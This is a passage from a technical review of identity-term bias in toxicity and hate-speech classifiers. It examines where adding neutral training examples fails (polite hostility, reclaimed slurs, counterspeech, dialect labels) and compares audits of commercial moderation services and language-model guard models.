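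The training times for supplementation are estimates based on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the amount of data. A classifier can miss much more abuse even when its AUC changes little, as happened with logit pairing.

The methods in the table can't be ranked by how well they reduce bias, because the studies used different networks, templates and identity terms. Even the uncorrected classifiers had very different bias scores. One trained on Wikipedia comments had an FPED of 7.413 in Dixon's experiment but only 2.77 in Liu and Avci's. The average score change between identity terms was 0.140 for Garg's uncorrected classifier and 0.008 for LinkedIn's. A method can also fail outside the study that introduced it. Attanasio's team applied Zhang's weighting to English tweets about women, and judging by its F1 scores, the classifier probably labeled nearly every tweet misogynous.

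## Errors that added neutral examples do not correct

Adding neutral examples targets one kind of error, in which a harmless text gets a high score because it names a group. Hartmann and colleagues looked for other kinds in a 5% sample of the errors that five commercial moderation services made in 2024 on two datasets, HateXplain and the mostly machine-written ToxiGen. Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and assigned each a cause, with the help of estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. The table lists the main causes of the false positives.

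| Cause of the false positive | Perspective | Range across all five services |
|---|---|---|
| Identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence | 6% | 6–27% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 9–35% |
| Slur used without hate | 23% | 5–23% |
| Reclaimed term | 0% | 0–10% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 6–9% |
| Dialect | 5% | 1–7% |
| Text that the coders themselves found hateful | 13% | 2–13% |

More neutral examples should help mainly with the first two causes, which together account for 22% of Perspective's false positives and 27% to 53% of the other services'. Perspective's low share fits its history of adding such examples, but the audit can't show that they are the reason. The shares also depend on what the two datasets contain.

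### Hostility in polite wording

A classifier has plenty of evidence besides the group's name when a comment contains an insult, but it may have almost none when the hostility is polite, and its result can then depend on the name.

Suppose a model starts from the average odds of toxicity in the Wikipedia data and multiplies them by a factor for each sign of abuse. The factor for "gay" is 12.7 before balancing and 1 after. In the table, the other words in the open insult multiply the odds by 50, while the other words in the first two texts do not change them.

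| Text containing "gay" | Score before balancing | Score after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Hostile statement in polite words | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Open insult | 0.99 | 0.84 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the balanced model passes the neutral statement and still catches the insult, but it misses the polite hostility. The original model caught the polite hostility only because it flagged everything containing the identity term. Neither model can tell the neutral statement from the polite hostility. To learn the difference, a model needs examples of polite hostility labelled as toxic as well as neutral examples.

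The narrower false negative gaps in the Wikipedia experiment don't rule this problem out, because the toxic templates that Dixon and colleagues give as examples are all openly abusive. The classifier in the toy model still flags sentences of that kind.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the services on Civil Comments, which contains mostly open hostility, and *ToxiGen*, whose hateful statements are mostly implicit and avoid slurs.

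| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | *ToxiGen*: harmless texts flagged | *ToxiGen*: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

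(OpenAI's 33.2% doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54%.)

Perspective, which Jigsaw had trained with supplementation, flagged fewer harmless *ToxiGen* texts and missed more hateful ones than the other classifiers. Supplementation can't be identified as the cause of the misses, because there is no version of Perspective trained without it to compare. Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers also missed more than half of the hateful texts.

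The threshold explains part of the result. Perspective's AUC on *ToxiGen* was 0.83, higher than Amazon's 0.79, so it ranked the texts better even though it missed far more of the hateful ones. Its scores were low, and a lower threshold would catch more hate but also flag more harmless texts. A threshold change would help less on a second dataset of implicit hate, written by people, because Perspective missed 55% of the hateful texts there while already flagging 22% of the harmless ones.

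In the coded sample, implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of each service's misses. Another 8–15% involved an unfamiliar name for the target group, which no list of ordinary identity terms would contain. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered scores. If the added examples are all cheerful statements about a group, the model could learn that a friendly tone makes any text safe.

For some groups, adding neutral examples would make classifiers miss more hate, so the training data needs more hateful examples instead. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* found that mentioning women or disabled people made several classifiers less likely to predict hate, and that the classifiers also missed much more of the hate against these groups. In the misogyny study, too, the added examples increased the number of missed texts.

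### Harmless texts with hostile words

Reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and quoted abuse are harmless, but they contain words that usually signal abuse. Training on an encyclopedia passage about gay history does little to help a model classify a friendly greeting that contains a slur. Twitter's keyword search found some of the relevant words, but adding random tweets with those words also added abusive tweets.

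Language models have trouble with reclaimed slurs too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged each post. Agreement between the models and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, nearly every model did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use in the set.

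The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models. WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. The annotators also answered as if the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only defined the task. Some of the disagreement may come from this missing information.

Information about the author or the conversation is often missing in real moderation as well. The same words can be friendly from one author and abusive from another, but a classifier that sees only the text must give both posts the same score. Adding harmless copies to the training data lowers the score for both. The classifier would need some of the missing context to tell them apart.

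When someone quotes or replies to an insult in order to reject it, the surrounding words usually show the rejection, and a model could learn to use them. But Wang and Song found that the recent language model MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted, but it still penalised them. The errors were spread evenly across groups, so balancing the identity terms would not have removed them.

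A developer could instead add real counterspeech to the training data. These examples would still be harmless, but they would contain the hostile phrase as well as the group's name. They would take more work to collect than Wikipedia snippets, because a search for hostile phrases returns plenty of real abuse and people would have to sort the results.

### When edited examples increase false positives

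Counterfactual examples seem well suited to teaching a model about context. An editor makes the smallest change to a text that flips its label, for example from sexist to harmless. This differs from the gender swapping described earlier, where the label stays the same. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether training on both the original and edited texts reduces false positives on posts that mention identities.

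Researchers trained classifiers for sexism and for hate speech, with and without edited texts in the training data. When included, edited texts made up about half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. Those for hate speech were both hateful and harmless, while those for sexism were all harmless. One test used real posts containing gendered words or identity terms. The other used either HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test sentences, or only the part of it that concerns women. The table shows the results for BERT.

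| Task and test | False positives, original data | False positives, with edits | Misses, original data | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

False positives rose in three of the four tests. A simpler model that only counted words had more false positives in all four.

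The sexism result is striking because the edited examples were all harmless, like the texts added in supplementation. To see what can go wrong, suppose an editor makes "Women are terrible drivers" non-sexist by changing "women" to "teenagers". The training data then contains a sexist and a non-sexist sentence that differ only in their first word, so the model learns to rely even more on "women" as a sign of sexism. If the editor writes "Women are good drivers" instead, "women" appears under both labels and the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

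Sen and colleagues found support for this explanation when they separated the types of edit. On HateCheck, models trained only on edits to gendered words or identity terms had the highest false positive rates. Training on a mixture of edits reduced the bias without lowering F1 for hate speech. The one improvement in the table is also consistent with this explanation, since 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words. The original model flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", but the model trained with those edits correctly did not.

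Classifiers trained on the edited data produced more false positives, but they missed less abuse in every test, and their F1 rose. Some of the extra false positives may come from a general upward shift in scores, particularly for sexism, where the share of sexist training texts rose from about 44% to 50%. The study reports no AUC, so it's hard to say how much a new threshold would help. The lesson for supplementation is that harmless examples must keep the identity term.

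### Labels that treat a dialect as toxic

Adding neutral examples corrects the mix of comments but leaves their labels unchanged, which is a problem when annotators mistake ordinary dialect words for abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues, who found that markers of African American English were more closely linked to hate speech than markers of white-aligned English. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) reports in its error notes that some of the African American English tweets labelled abusive contained a variant of the n-word but did not seem abusive to the researchers, which suggests how this happens.

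Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts in a dialect. Of these, 100 are abusive, and annotators wrongly label another 200 as toxic, so 30% are labeled toxic. Balancing by identity term does not address posts that contain no listed term. If the developer has the same annotators label more posts in the dialect, they will label about 30% of those as toxic too. The developer could add Wikipedia articles without using the annotators, but the articles are written in standard English and could teach the model that standard English is safe.

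The developer could treat the dialect itself as a term and apply the balancing formula, which gives about 2,125 more harmless posts at a target of 9.6%. Adding them would weaken the link between the dialect and toxicity, but the 200 wrong labels would remain. Choosing the posts would also require someone who recognises harmless posts more reliably than the original annotators did, and that person could correct the 200 labels directly. The test set needs the same correction, because a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes looks accurate when tested on labels from the same people.

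Better labels do not remove the need for balancing, though. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, harmless comments about identity groups received higher toxicity scores than other harmless comments in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. This held for every training strategy, including training on the better labels alone.

Dialect bias also occurs in newer models. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, describes an audit in which several language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard American English. Swapping "gay" for "straight" in a set of templates would not reveal this bias.

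### What recent audits measure

Audits can reach opposite conclusions about the same service. Hartmann and colleagues took 34 pairs of terms, each matching a minority group with a majority group, and swapped them in almost 35,000 sentence pairs, most of which came from templates written by Dixon's team. Scores were on average 0.24 higher for "gay" than for its majority counterpart, so the word itself still affected scores in 2024. OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased of the five. Google's service did badly in the audit's other tests, flagging 385 of 400 *ToxiGen* texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

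*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four closed services, including three of the same ones, and ranked them in the opposite order, with OpenAI's the least fair and Google's the fairest. The disparities were largest for sexual orientation.

Much of the conflict comes from the measures used. Achara and Chhabra's main measure, demographic parity, compares the share of comments about each group that a service flags, whether or not they are toxic. A service can score well by flagging nearly everything or by flagging comments at random. An accurate service can score badly because some groups attract more abuse than others. A second measure compares comments with a similar tone towards the group, which only partly solves the problem.

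Differences in wording can mislead in the same way. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But a filter that only looks for listed sexual words flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences. Nearly all of them contained such a word, so the gap can't be attributed to the mention of Central Americans. In a sample of 500, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guard models flagged. This suggests many false positives, although the sample deliberately included extra cases where the systems disagreed.

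In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models on 421 HateCheck templates, filling in each one for seven groups so that the wording was otherwise identical. On the full test suite, GLM-5.3-Flash had flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. On the identical templates, its excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), and the gap was close to zero for most other groups and models. Eight of GLM-5.3-Flash's 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

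The gaps in missed hate remained. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations show that they judged statements about women by a different standard. Hy4 called a statement of disdain for "these women" a personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women.

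Adding neutral examples would correct few of the false positives that models like these still produce. Most of these come from slurs and quotations, and more neutral sentences with "Black" or "gay" would not change how a model classifies those. For women, the models instead miss toxic comments, and neutral examples would be more likely to worsen that error. However, only 96 of the templates were harmless, and all were short, so the result does not show that group names have no effect in longer comments.

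Wang and colleagues found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. This also suggests that single words do not explain every error, but it does not rule out identity-term bias. Neutral identity terms such as "gay" are not offensive, so a comment flagged merely for containing one would belong to this half. The half is so large mainly because comments without offensive terms are far more common, even though the model was less likely to flag them than comments with such terms.

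In the same study, topic had a small effect that no list of identity terms would prevent. Saying that a comment came from a discussion about politics raised the false positive rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a neutral introduction.

### Models without a training set for the task

A developer who uses a general language model for moderation often just writes instructions in a prompt. The developer then has no set of labelled comments in which to count toxic and harmless uses of "gay" or to which to add neutral examples. The model may have learned a skewed association from its original training text, which the developer can't change. Makers of guard models, which are trained for moderation, can add examples, as OpenAI and Google did.

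Adding a better definition of hate speech to the prompt does not reliably correct the errors. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations included the statement that immigrants were not on the list.

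When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. For Google's ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules, and F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model was more likely to miss real abuse.

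The closest equivalent to supplementation would be to put labelled examples in the prompt, such as a harmless self-description, a reclaimed slur and a polite but hostile statement about the same group. Wang and Song leave prompts with worked examples to future research. A few examples could show the model how to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, but they can't match the thousands of varied texts that supplementation adds for a single term.
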